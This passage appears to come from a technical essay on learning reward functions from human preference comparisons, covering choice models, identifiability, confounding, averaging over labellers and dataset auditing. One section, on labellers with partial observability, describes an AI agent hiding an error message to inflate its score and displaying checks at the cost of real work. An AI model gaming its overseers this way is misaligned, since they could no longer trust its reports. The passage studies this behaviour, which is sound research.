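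Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to the model because the model's designers restricted the possible characters in advance. The model's noise setting ranges from random to perfect choice, so no character seeks out what they want least, and the only systematic failings are false beliefs and impatience. The characters were also invented, so the experiments could show that the model's inferences closely resemble people's, but not that either are correct. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

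### Labellers who see only part of what happened

False beliefs matter particularly when labellers judge an AI agent whose work they can't fully see. For instance, a labeller may see a coding agent's final report but not the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what RLHF rewards in this situation if the developer assumes labellers see everything. The invented scores below illustrate the two faults it defines.

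| Agent's behaviour | True value | Value as the labeller sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Does careful checks that the labeller can't see | 6 | 5 |
| Hides an error message | 4 | 7 |
| Does fewer checks and spends the time displaying them | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Hiding the error is deceptive inflation, in which the agent raises its score by increasing how much the labeller overestimates its work. Displaying the checks is overjustification, because the labeller no longer underestimates the work but the work itself is worse. Standard training would favour both agents over the careful one.

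The paper proves that if standard training settles on a policy that isn't the best, and would reject the one that is, the chosen policy must show at least one of these faults. The value that labellers see equals the true value plus their overestimates minus their underestimates, so if one policy looks better than another but is worse, labellers must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. A developer who modelled what labellers could see would have reason to give a clean report less credit, because hiding an error also produces one.

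### Judging a stretch of behaviour

Labellers sometimes compare unfinished stretches of behaviour, such as the first few moves that two agents made on the same task. The developer then has to assume how labellers score each stretch. Most work has assumed that they use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the stretch. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and both agents start five steps from a goal. One takes two steps towards it and the other two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so this rule predicts that labellers will choose each agent equally often, although most people would surely prefer the first.

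Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far a stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from that point on. The agent that approached the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The agent that moved away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If preferences follow the logistic formula with regret in place of reward, the first agent has a 98% chance of being preferred.

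To test the two rules, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van gained or lost money for reaching its destination, collecting coins or hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret rule predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret rule typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. The advantage was small, and both rules left most of the variation unexplained. The regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often with small samples of these preferences, but both rules always did so with large samples.

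The rules also differ in what they can recover from unlimited data. Adding two points to every step would turn each one-point penalty into a one-point gain. Partial return would still predict the same choices between stretches of equal length, but the best policy would be to wander forever instead of reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret rule avoids this problem and recovers a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. Their proof assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour.

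Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object to that assumption in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* because developers often want AI to help with decisions that people cannot make well themselves. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the left edge of the map, it will reappear on the right. They will approve when the robot moves left. A learner that uses the regret rule and knows the real map will conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

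Marklund and Van Roy instead propose the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the future reward the person expects from the end of the stretch onward. The learner estimates these expectations separately from the reward, and the person's expectations don't have to be correct. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one of them believed that the edges wrapped around. Their choices differed, yet the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step paths to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both paths in a pair ended at the same place, because the expectations then cancelled out.

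They also worked out whether each rule recovers the person's goals when people actually follow a different one.

| Rule people follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct |
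| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three on this evidence, though the table assumes unlimited data and the simulated people followed the rule exactly. In most language-model training, labellers compare single replies, and the differences between these rules largely disappear. These differences matter more as developers train agents on long tasks, where a labeller may approve of an early step only because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it leads to a solution.

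### What a wrong rule costs

Some errors in a choice model are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how such errors affect inverse reinforcement learning, the general name for inferring rewards from behaviour. For a version of the noisily rational rule that covers sequences of actions, it finds that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly if the rule is wrong about how noisy the person is, but not if it is wrong in any other way. This matches the table of three people above, in which confusing the careful chooser with the careless one did not change the ranking. Ignoring a labeller's steady preference for long replies is a different kind of mistake, and adjusting the noise level cannot correct it.

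*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very slight misdescription of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Such results don't show how often this happens. Typical cases may be much milder, since most random errors about the options did no harm in the simulations by Freedman and colleagues. But real labellers' mistakes are unlikely to be random, so the biased simulation is probably the better guide to them.

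The choice model may also fail for reasons unrelated to human bias. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that a developer may have only short-term data on each person. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for hard exercises and spend an hour getting them wrong. A model given only that hour of data might infer that the student enjoys failing, or that the chatbot should have offered easier exercises. A record of the whole term could show that the student was preparing for an exam. The student acted sensibly, so a better account of irrationality would not correct the error.

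### Training people to fit the rule

Developers can also address the mismatch by changing how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught every participant how the game awarded points, so they knew the true reward and could compare it with the reward a learner recovered. Then they tried to make participants' choices follow either partial return or regret.

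Displaying the relevant number beside each path (in groups of about 40 people) and teaching people to calculate it (in groups of ten) both brought choices closer to the intended rule. When participants learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret. Those taught regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

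Changing the question is much easier. The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards partial return, while asking which reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to favour a third rule significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these results are too fragile to justify recommending any particular wording. They suggest that a preference depends partly on the question, so developers should record the exact wording.

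Training labellers can bring their choices closer to a rule, but it does not correct a poor rule. Participants trained on partial return followed it more closely than the control group, but the rewards learned from their choices led to worse driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happened because partial return cannot determine the reward. They also cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system. A choice may then express what the labeller thinks the system should learn instead of the labeller's own judgement.

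### Estimating wants and mistakes together

A developer can estimate the choice model's settings along with the person's preferences instead of fixing them in advance. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, with three language models as subjects instead of people. The models played three games with a scripted partner. In two of them, each player chose how much to contribute to a common purpose, and in the third, how much effort to put into extracting a shared resource. A small contribution could mean that a model cared little about its partner, or that it planned only one round ahead or gave little weight to later rounds.

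The method therefore estimates both what the player values and how it chooses. The first set of estimates covers how much the player values its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The second covers how precisely it chooses, how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts the future, how often it acts at random, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action. If a player often repeats its actions, the method can attribute a repeated action partly to habit and draw a weaker conclusion about what the player values.

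Language models are useful subjects because researchers can tell them what to value. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 sets of instructions, such as caring only about the environment. For the 23 with a definite target, the estimated preferences correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. The joint method also predicted unseen choices better than a method that estimated preferences while assuming optimal planning. But for models told to care only about the environment, the instructed weight on it was 1, while the average estimate was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Researchers can't tell from the choices whether the models followed the instruction less well in the second game or the method estimated their preferences wrongly.

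Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Part of the separation comes from their assumptions. They fixed the overall size of the preference weights, because larger weights would have the same effect as more precise choosing. They also set the starting probabilities to favour nearly optimal behaviour, so the method attributes a choice to a failing only when the data support it.

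A developer could extend an ordinary preference model in the same way, by adding a term for a labeller's habit of picking longer replies:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B)).

The developer would keep r as the reward and discard b after training. But r can also depend on length. A reward that rises by one point per unit of length, with b = 0, predicts the same choices as a reward that ignores length, with b = 1. Only the first would train a policy to write longer replies. To decide between them, the developer needs an assumption about labellers or evidence beyond these choices.

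## Checking whether the data can separate rival motives

Before asking whether labellers want long replies or pick them out of habit, a developer needs data that show whether length affected their choices. Suppose that in every pair, one reply is both more accurate and longer than the other, by one unit each, and that labellers choose it 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 88% chance means that reply's reward is about 2 points higher, so the weights on accuracy and length add up to about 2. The data do not determine how to divide that total between the two features.

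Now suppose the developer adds pairs in which the more accurate reply is the same length as the other, or one unit shorter. Three ways of dividing the points, which agreed on the original pairs, now predict different results for the accurate reply:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Wins when also longer | Wins when the same length | Wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
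| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

The equal-length pairs help to choose between the rows, but another million pairs of the original kind would not. If accurate replies win 88% of the equal-length pairs, length gets a weight of 0. If they win only 50%, labellers are ignoring accuracy, and length gets the full 2 points.

In that last case, the reward model does something close to explaining away. Length accounts for all of the accurate replies' earlier wins, so the model doesn't give accuracy the credit it otherwise might have. The data would still show only that length influenced the labellers, not whether they wanted longer replies.

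### What comparisons leave undetermined

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. In the original pairs, the sum of the two weights is identifiable but the separate weights are not.

Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt doesn't change any predictions, even if the constant differs between prompts. The policy also stays the same, because it only chooses between replies to the same prompt.

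*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity is harmless. It puts reward functions in the same class if they would produce exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every member of a class gives the same result. Two rewards that differ only by a shift for each prompt pass this test, since they have the same best policy. The rewards in the first and last rows of the table fail it, because one favours short accurate replies over long inaccurate ones and the other does the reverse.

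Their theorems cover agents that act in a sequence of steps. If people compare whole runs from start to finish, and choose by the noisily rational rule, the data leave open how the reward is spread over the steps. Let Φ assign any number to each situation, with the same number for every starting situation, and let γ be the rate at which later rewards lose value. Then

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

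predicts the same choices. Over a whole run, each added term cancels against the next, leaving only the starting value, which is the same for every run. The best policy doesn't change either, so a developer who only wants that policy can ignore the ambiguity.

Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose replies A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. People who always chose the reply with the higher reward would rank them in the same order if B's reward were 2. People who follow the Bradley–Terry formula would choose B over C 73% of the time if B's reward were 1 and 88% of the time if it were 2, so how often they choose C shows the size of the gap. The size matters when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of A or C is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than B if B's reward is 1 and worse if it is 2.

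This bonus depends on labellers making errors exactly as the formula assumes, and on having enough data to measure each rate precisely. A dataset can therefore single out one reward function that is wrong, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats ambiguity and a wrong choice model as separate problems.

Even if the ambiguity remains, the developer has to choose a reward. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. The driver may always speed or may speed only when late, so the predicted speed on a day with plenty of time is either 100 or 50 km/h. The paper suggests choosing the reward with the smallest worst-case error, which here gives 75 km/h, a speed that neither explanation predicts.

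A developer with only the original pairs could hedge in the same way by giving accuracy and length one point each. On equal-length pairs, the predictions would then be off by at most 23 percentage points, compared with 38 if both points went to the wrong feature. But a policy trained on this hedged reward would still pad its replies even if labellers cared only about accuracy, so the developer still has to find out what motivated them.

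### Who sees which pair

A feature of a reply can be correlated with another feature of the reply, as in the cases so far, or with something about the person choosing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse both problems with the methods medical researchers use to estimate a drug's effect. The treatment is the prompt and its two replies, and the outcome is the recorded choice. The aim is to predict how a person would have chosen if shown a different pair.

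They list conditions under which ordinary preference data can support such predictions:

| Condition | Meaning | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the person makes on seeing that pair | The website cuts off one reply, but the dataset keeps all of it |
| Unconfoundedness | Which pairs people see is unrelated to how they would choose | People write their own prompts, and what they ask about reflects what they like |
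| Positivity | Every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing | Nobody could collect every possible text |
| Latent positivity | Every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing | Accurate replies are always longer |

Positivity cannot realistically hold for language, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with latent positivity. They also have to assume that a limited set of features captures everything about the text that affects the reward. The developer can then predict choices between new replies from choices between old ones with the same features. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several settings may allow weaker ones.

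The features must describe the prompt as well as the response. People want a summary to be more concise than a story, so how much a model rewards brevity should depend on the task. If a dataset contained short summaries and long stories, but no long summaries or short stories, it could not show how much labellers cared about length within either task.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with medical experts, who are more likely than other users to ask about niche topics, which draw replies full of jargon, and to enjoy such replies. Expertise is a confounder because it affects both the pairs of replies people see and the choices they make. A reward model trained on this data could learn that niche questions should be answered with jargon, and would then favour the wrong kind of answer for a worried patient who asked the same question. Assigning prompts to people at random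 would break the link between expertise and topic, since patients would also judge replies to niche questions.

### What weak separation costs

Features in real data are seldom perfectly correlated. To measure the effect of imperfect correlation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took replies from the UltraFeedback dataset, which are scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following. They generated the choices with a formula that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, so they knew the true motive. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. The reward models received the text and the choices, but not the scores.

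The last column below gives accuracy on test pairs in which one reply was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column gives the share of training pairs that would have this conflict if the differences in scores followed a bell curve. That share is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

| Correlation in training | Training pairs in conflict | Accuracy on pairs like the training data | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
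|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation, probably because the two features partly cancel and leave a smaller gap in reward. The fair baseline for the last column is therefore 64.5%. As the correlation rose, accuracy on conflicting pairs fell almost seven points from that baseline, while accuracy on familiar pairs fell less than two. A developer who tested the model only on pairs like the training data would have seen only the smaller drop. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to the conditions of an ordinary training run.

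The weights were identifiable in all of these training sets, so with unlimited data the models could in principle have recovered them. The loss occurred because too few of the 15,000 pairs were informative.

A second experiment varied how strongly the labeller's aim was confounded with the type of prompt. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged some pairs by which reply was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The two groups also have different prompts, because people testing for harm write provocative ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had added artificial labels so that every pair had a preferred reply under each aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore build training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the aim matched the prompt type in anywhere from half the pairs, as random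 assignment would produce, to all of them.

Researchers trained three kinds of reward model and gave each one the labeller's aim. The basic model took the aim as an extra input. The second had a separate output for each aim, and the third added a penalty for internal features that revealed the aim. The table shows how well each model predicted choices when the aim and prompt did not match, such as when a labeller looking for helpfulness saw a provocative prompt.

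| Training pairs with matching aim and prompt | Basic model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When aim and prompt always matched, every model did little better than guessing, and the more elaborate designs gave no advantage. When a fifth of the pairs were exceptions, the third model closed about three quarters of the gap between that result and the result with random assignment. A modest number of pairs that break the usual pattern can therefore help a great deal, provided the model can use them.

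Both experiments used artificial choices, which made it possible to check the answers. The second also revealed the labeller's aim, whereas a developer who collects choices from users usually has no record of what those users were trying to achieve.

### Averaging over people who want different things

Random assignment prevents confounding, but people still differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the instructions they received or a lapse of attention. A standard reward model has to give each reply one score, so it averages over the hidden context.

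They illustrate the result with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. It learns from users' choices, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% need it badly. With invented values:

| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average value | Share of choices |
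|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Covers something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Explaining the grant does more good on average, but the reward model scores it 1.4 points below leaving it out, because that gap predicts that 80% of choices will favour leaving it out. If the grant were worth only 0.5 to low-income users, the average value of explaining it would fall to 0.1 and leaving it out would be better, yet every choice would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average value from comparisons alone when the context is hidden.

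They also prove that the standard method instead ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by its average chance of beating each of the alternatives. This is because training can reduce the Bradley–Terry loss by raising a reply's score when it wins more often than the model predicts and lowering the score when it wins less often. Training therefore settles where each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores end up in the same order as the actual averages. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of alternatives equally likely to appear.

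A Borda count can produce a different winner from the majority's first choice. If three of five labellers rank a blunt reply first, a kind one second and a vague one third, while the other two rank them kind, vague, blunt, the kind reply wins by 7 points to the blunt reply's 6.

| Reply | Against blunt | Against kind | Against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
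| Kind | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most labellers prefer the blunt reply to the kind one, but the reward model scores the kind one higher because everyone prefers it to the vague one. If the developer removed the vague replies, the blunt one would rank first, even though the labellers' preferences would be the same. How much the model rewards kindness therefore depends partly on which other replies are in the dataset.

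Averaging is often harmless. If people's judgements vary by the same random amount for every reply, the ranking by Borda count matches the ranking by average value. Averaging causes problems when disagreements affect some replies more than others, as with the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect these disagreements. Their reward model gives each reply a range of scores, described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. They then calculate

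r² = variation in the means / (variation in the means + average squared spread).

A low r² indicates that much of the variation comes from something that isn't in the model's input. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness choices, but 0.53 for one trained on both. The model trained on both had detected signs of the two sets of instructions, although its training data didn't identify them. A second version of the method gave lower values throughout but showed the same pattern.

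Using the spread also made the model less likely to favour harmful replies. A standard reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. Scoring replies by the bottom end of their range cut this to 13%, because many harmful replies were helpful by one standard and terrible by the other. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. However, developers can use r² only as a sign that something is missing, not to find out whether labellers differed in income, instructions or mood.

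### Reading a dataset before training on it

All these checks require the developer to know which features might matter. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues describe a three-step method for finding such features automatically.

The first step is to find ways the two replies in a pair tend to differ. A language model turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the method subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few components. The network has 32 components for the whole dataset but uses only about four for each pair, which tends to make each component represent a distinct kind of difference.

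In the second step, a language model reads five pairs that score highly on an ingredient and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another language model then checks the description by marking which reply in each of 300 new pairs fits it better. The method keeps the description only if these marks agree with the ingredient's values more than chance would explain.

The third step uses people's choices for the first time. For each feature, it fits

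P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference),

where α allows for a general lean towards one side. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between replies of equal length.

Movva and colleagues call the features from the first two steps measurable preferences, because a dataset can only show what people think of features that vary within its pairs. They call the features that predict choices in the third step expressed preferences. In the table that opened this section, accuracy and length both varied, but the original pairs could not separate a preference for one from a preference for the other.

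The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on how developers generate the replies. Two of the seven datasets in the study, PRISM and Community Alignment, both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its replies from 21 language models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four replies that reflected diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they suggested luxury or budget options. Developers can compare replies in this way before paying for any labels.

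The expressed preferences varied widely. The table gives the percentage-point change in a reply's predicted chance of winning when it shows a feature more than the competing reply does.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where visitors to a website vote between chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
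| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit comments | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets adds a hidden context, because the reward model's input doesn't identify which group of people made each choice. Labellers within a dataset also differ. Those in Community Alignment generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference.

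The features capture much of what a reward model learns. On average, they achieved 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing, and 67% of the improvement from a reward model trained on the text. The share of the reward model's improvement ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of the improvement came from something the features missed.

Another check comes from labellers' own explanations. Some labellers in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a reply, and the method never used these notes. In 5,000 cases, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features active for that pair of replies. It found a mention 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is decent evidence that the features concern things labellers noticed, but weaker evidence about what they wanted, because the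 test ignored direction. A labeller who praised a reply's discussion of AI would count as matching a feature described as avoiding AI.

Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not cause people's choices. For example, labellers strongly rejected replies that stressed sustainability, although 75% of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the examples, they probably disliked being lectured on something they had not asked about, rather than concern for the environment itself. When one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, the losing reply said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. A reward model could fit the labellers' choices just as well by penalising every mention of sustainability, including in replies to people who want to cut their emissions. Only prompts from such people would separate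 the two explanations.

The regression has a similar weakness. It includes length but normally only one other feature at a time, so that feature's estimated effect can include the effect of another feature that accompanies it. On LMArena, for instance, voters disliked replies that avoided sexual content, which might have reflected their dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues checked by adding refusals to the regression, and found that voters still disliked replies that avoided sexual content. Controlling for a feature works only if the data contain enough pairs in which the two features vary separately.

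The method is also unsuited to the example of accuracy and length. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions, and others with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. A developer who suspects that length is a proxy for accuracy will have to measure accuracy separately.

A feature can affect a reward model trained on people's choices even if it did not cause those choices. When the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would score 25%). Its performance on other tests hardly changed.

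### Deciding which pairs to collect next

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs that differ in a single feature, concentrating on cases where the model is least certain, and asking some labellers for their reasons. Together with the other findings, this suggests a procedure:

1. List the plausible motives and rival explanations, and choose a measurable feature for each. Include the type of prompt and any groups of labellers who may want different things. An automatic search like that of Movva and colleagues can add features nobody thought of.
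2. Score both replies in every existing pair on these features, then count how often each two features favour different replies. Do this separately for each type of prompt and group of labellers, since an overall balance can hide a gap in one of them.
3. Fit several reward models that explain the existing choices about equally well but credit different features. Look for new pairs on which their predictions disagree most.
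4. Generate those pairs deliberately, by asking a language model for a short accurate reply and a long inaccurate one, for example. Waiting for such pairs to turn up by chance may take a long time.
5. Assign the pairs to labellers at random, and record who judged what and under which instructions.
6. Keep some of the new pairs for testing, and refit the models on the rest.

The third step can save a lot of labelling. For an equal-length pair, the model that puts both points on accuracy gives the accurate reply an 88% chance of winning, while the model that puts both on length gives it 50%. When the accurate reply is shorter, the figures are 88% and 12%. If accuracy is the real motive, about three of these conflicting pairs will typically favour the accuracy model by 100 to 1, whereas it would take about 14 equal-length pairs. Results from the conflicting pairs give the difference between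 the two weights, and results from the original pairs give their sum, which is enough to calculate both.

That calculation assumes that the effects of the two features add up. It will mislead if labellers care about length only when they can't judge accuracy, so some equal-length pairs are worth collecting as a check. These pairs are hard to produce because rewriting a reply to make it more accurate tends to change other things as well.

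By the test that Skalse and colleagues propose, developers can stop ruling out reward functions once all the remaining candidates would lead to the same policy. Sometimes they will have to stop sooner. For example, a complete answer to a complicated question can seldom be brief, so pairs of answers that separate completeness from length may be too rare to collect in useful numbers. How much reward the model assigns to each quality will then depend on how the developer trains it.

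## How training divides credit between rival motives

Training produces a single scoring function, even when many fit the data. In the previous section's example, any two weights on accuracy and length that added up to 2 fitted the original pairs equally well. The training method determines which two weights a training run on those pairs ends with.

### Splitting the credit for one pair

The simplest case is a single pair that many labellers judge. Reply A leads by 1 unit of accuracy and 2 units of length, and 88% of labellers choose it. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, to discourage extreme solutions:

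loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × (w_acc² + w_len²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the lowest loss, the data's pull on each weight exactly balances the penalty's. The data's pull is the prediction error (the share of labellers who chose A, minus the share the model predicts) multiplied by the difference in that feature. So

λ × w_acc = error × 1 and λ × w_len = error × 2.

The error and λ are the same in both equations, so the weights are proportional to the feature differences, and length gets twice the weight of accuracy. Each feature adds its weight times its difference to A's lead, so length contributes four times as much as accuracy. If the penalty is light, the lead is about 2 points, with 1.6 from length and 0.4 from accuracy.

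This split depends on the units. If the developer measured length in units of 200 words instead of 100, the difference in length would be 1, and the two features would contribute equally. In units of 50 words, length would contribute 16 times as much as the other feature. A neural network has no explicit units, but some features change its internal activity much more than others, which has a similar effect.

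Removing the penalty doesn't remove the problem. If the weights start at zero, every step of ordinary gradient descent changes them in the same 1:2 ratio, so the split is the same. Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, cite a proof of the difference for linear models whose training examples can all be classified correctly. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and Adam towards the one whose largest weight is smallest. For the single pair, this gives:

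| Training method | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Points from accuracy | Points from length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, or a light penalty | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Adam, no penalty | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Both models give A an 88% chance of being preferred. If the more accurate reply were one unit shorter than the other, the first model would give it a 40% chance and the second 50%, a difference that nothing about the labellers explains.

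### What a full posterior would keep

A Bayesian learner would keep every plausible combination of weights and give each a probability. The penalty corresponds to a starting belief that both weights are probably close to zero, and the penalised solution is the single most probable combination. But the judgements of this pair establish only that

w_acc + 2 × w_len = 2.

Weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.8 on length satisfy this equation, and so do weights of 2 and 0. The two weights are therefore negatively correlated in the learner's beliefs, and each extra point of weight on accuracy takes half a point off the weight on length. This is explaining away, applied to the weights instead of to one labeller's motives.

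The difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose the developer collects equal-length pairs, and the more accurate reply wins 88% of them. The weight on accuracy must then be 2, so the Bayesian learner lowers the weight on length to 0. An ordinary model that trains only on the new pairs also raises accuracy to 2, but it leaves length at 0.8 because length never differs in those pairs. It would now give reply A in the original pair a 97% chance of winning. Training on the old and new pairs together would bring length down to 0, so a developer who adds informative pairs should keep training on the old ones too.

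Psychologists met the same problem in theories of how animals learn to predict rewards. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) compares the classic Rescorla–Wagner model, which stores one weight per cue, with a Bayesian version that also tracks how the weights vary together. Suppose a light and a tone together predict food, and later the light alone predicts it. Learners then respond less to the tone, even though it was absent from the later trials, an effect called backward blocking. The Bayesian version predicts this effect, but the classic model does not, because it changes only the weights of cues that are present. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* reports backward blocking in people too, though it notes that a modified Rescorla–Wagner rule could also produce it.

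### When the model sees accuracy poorly

Pairs that separate accuracy from length may still not be enough, because a reward model can measure length almost perfectly but can often only estimate accuracy. Suppose people care only about accuracy, and the strength of their preference between two replies equals the difference in accuracy. Suppose also that length and accuracy vary equally and have a correlation of 0.6. The model receives only a noisy reading of accuracy, with random noise as large as the real variation.

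A linear regression on this data gives the accuracy reading a weight of 0.39 and length a weight of 0.37, although length has no effect on what people want. In general, if ρ is the correlation and v is the variance of the noise relative to that of true accuracy,

weight on accuracy reading = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²),

weight on length = ρv / (1 + v − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.6, the weights change with the noise as follows:

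| Noise variance (v) | Weight on accuracy reading | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The false weight disappears only if the noise or the correlation is zero. The formulas don't depend on the number of examples, so more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the false weight more precise. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same problem in social science, where researchers often claim that one trait predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. If they measure the traits imperfectly, such claims can be false almost every time. The error rate is highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures.

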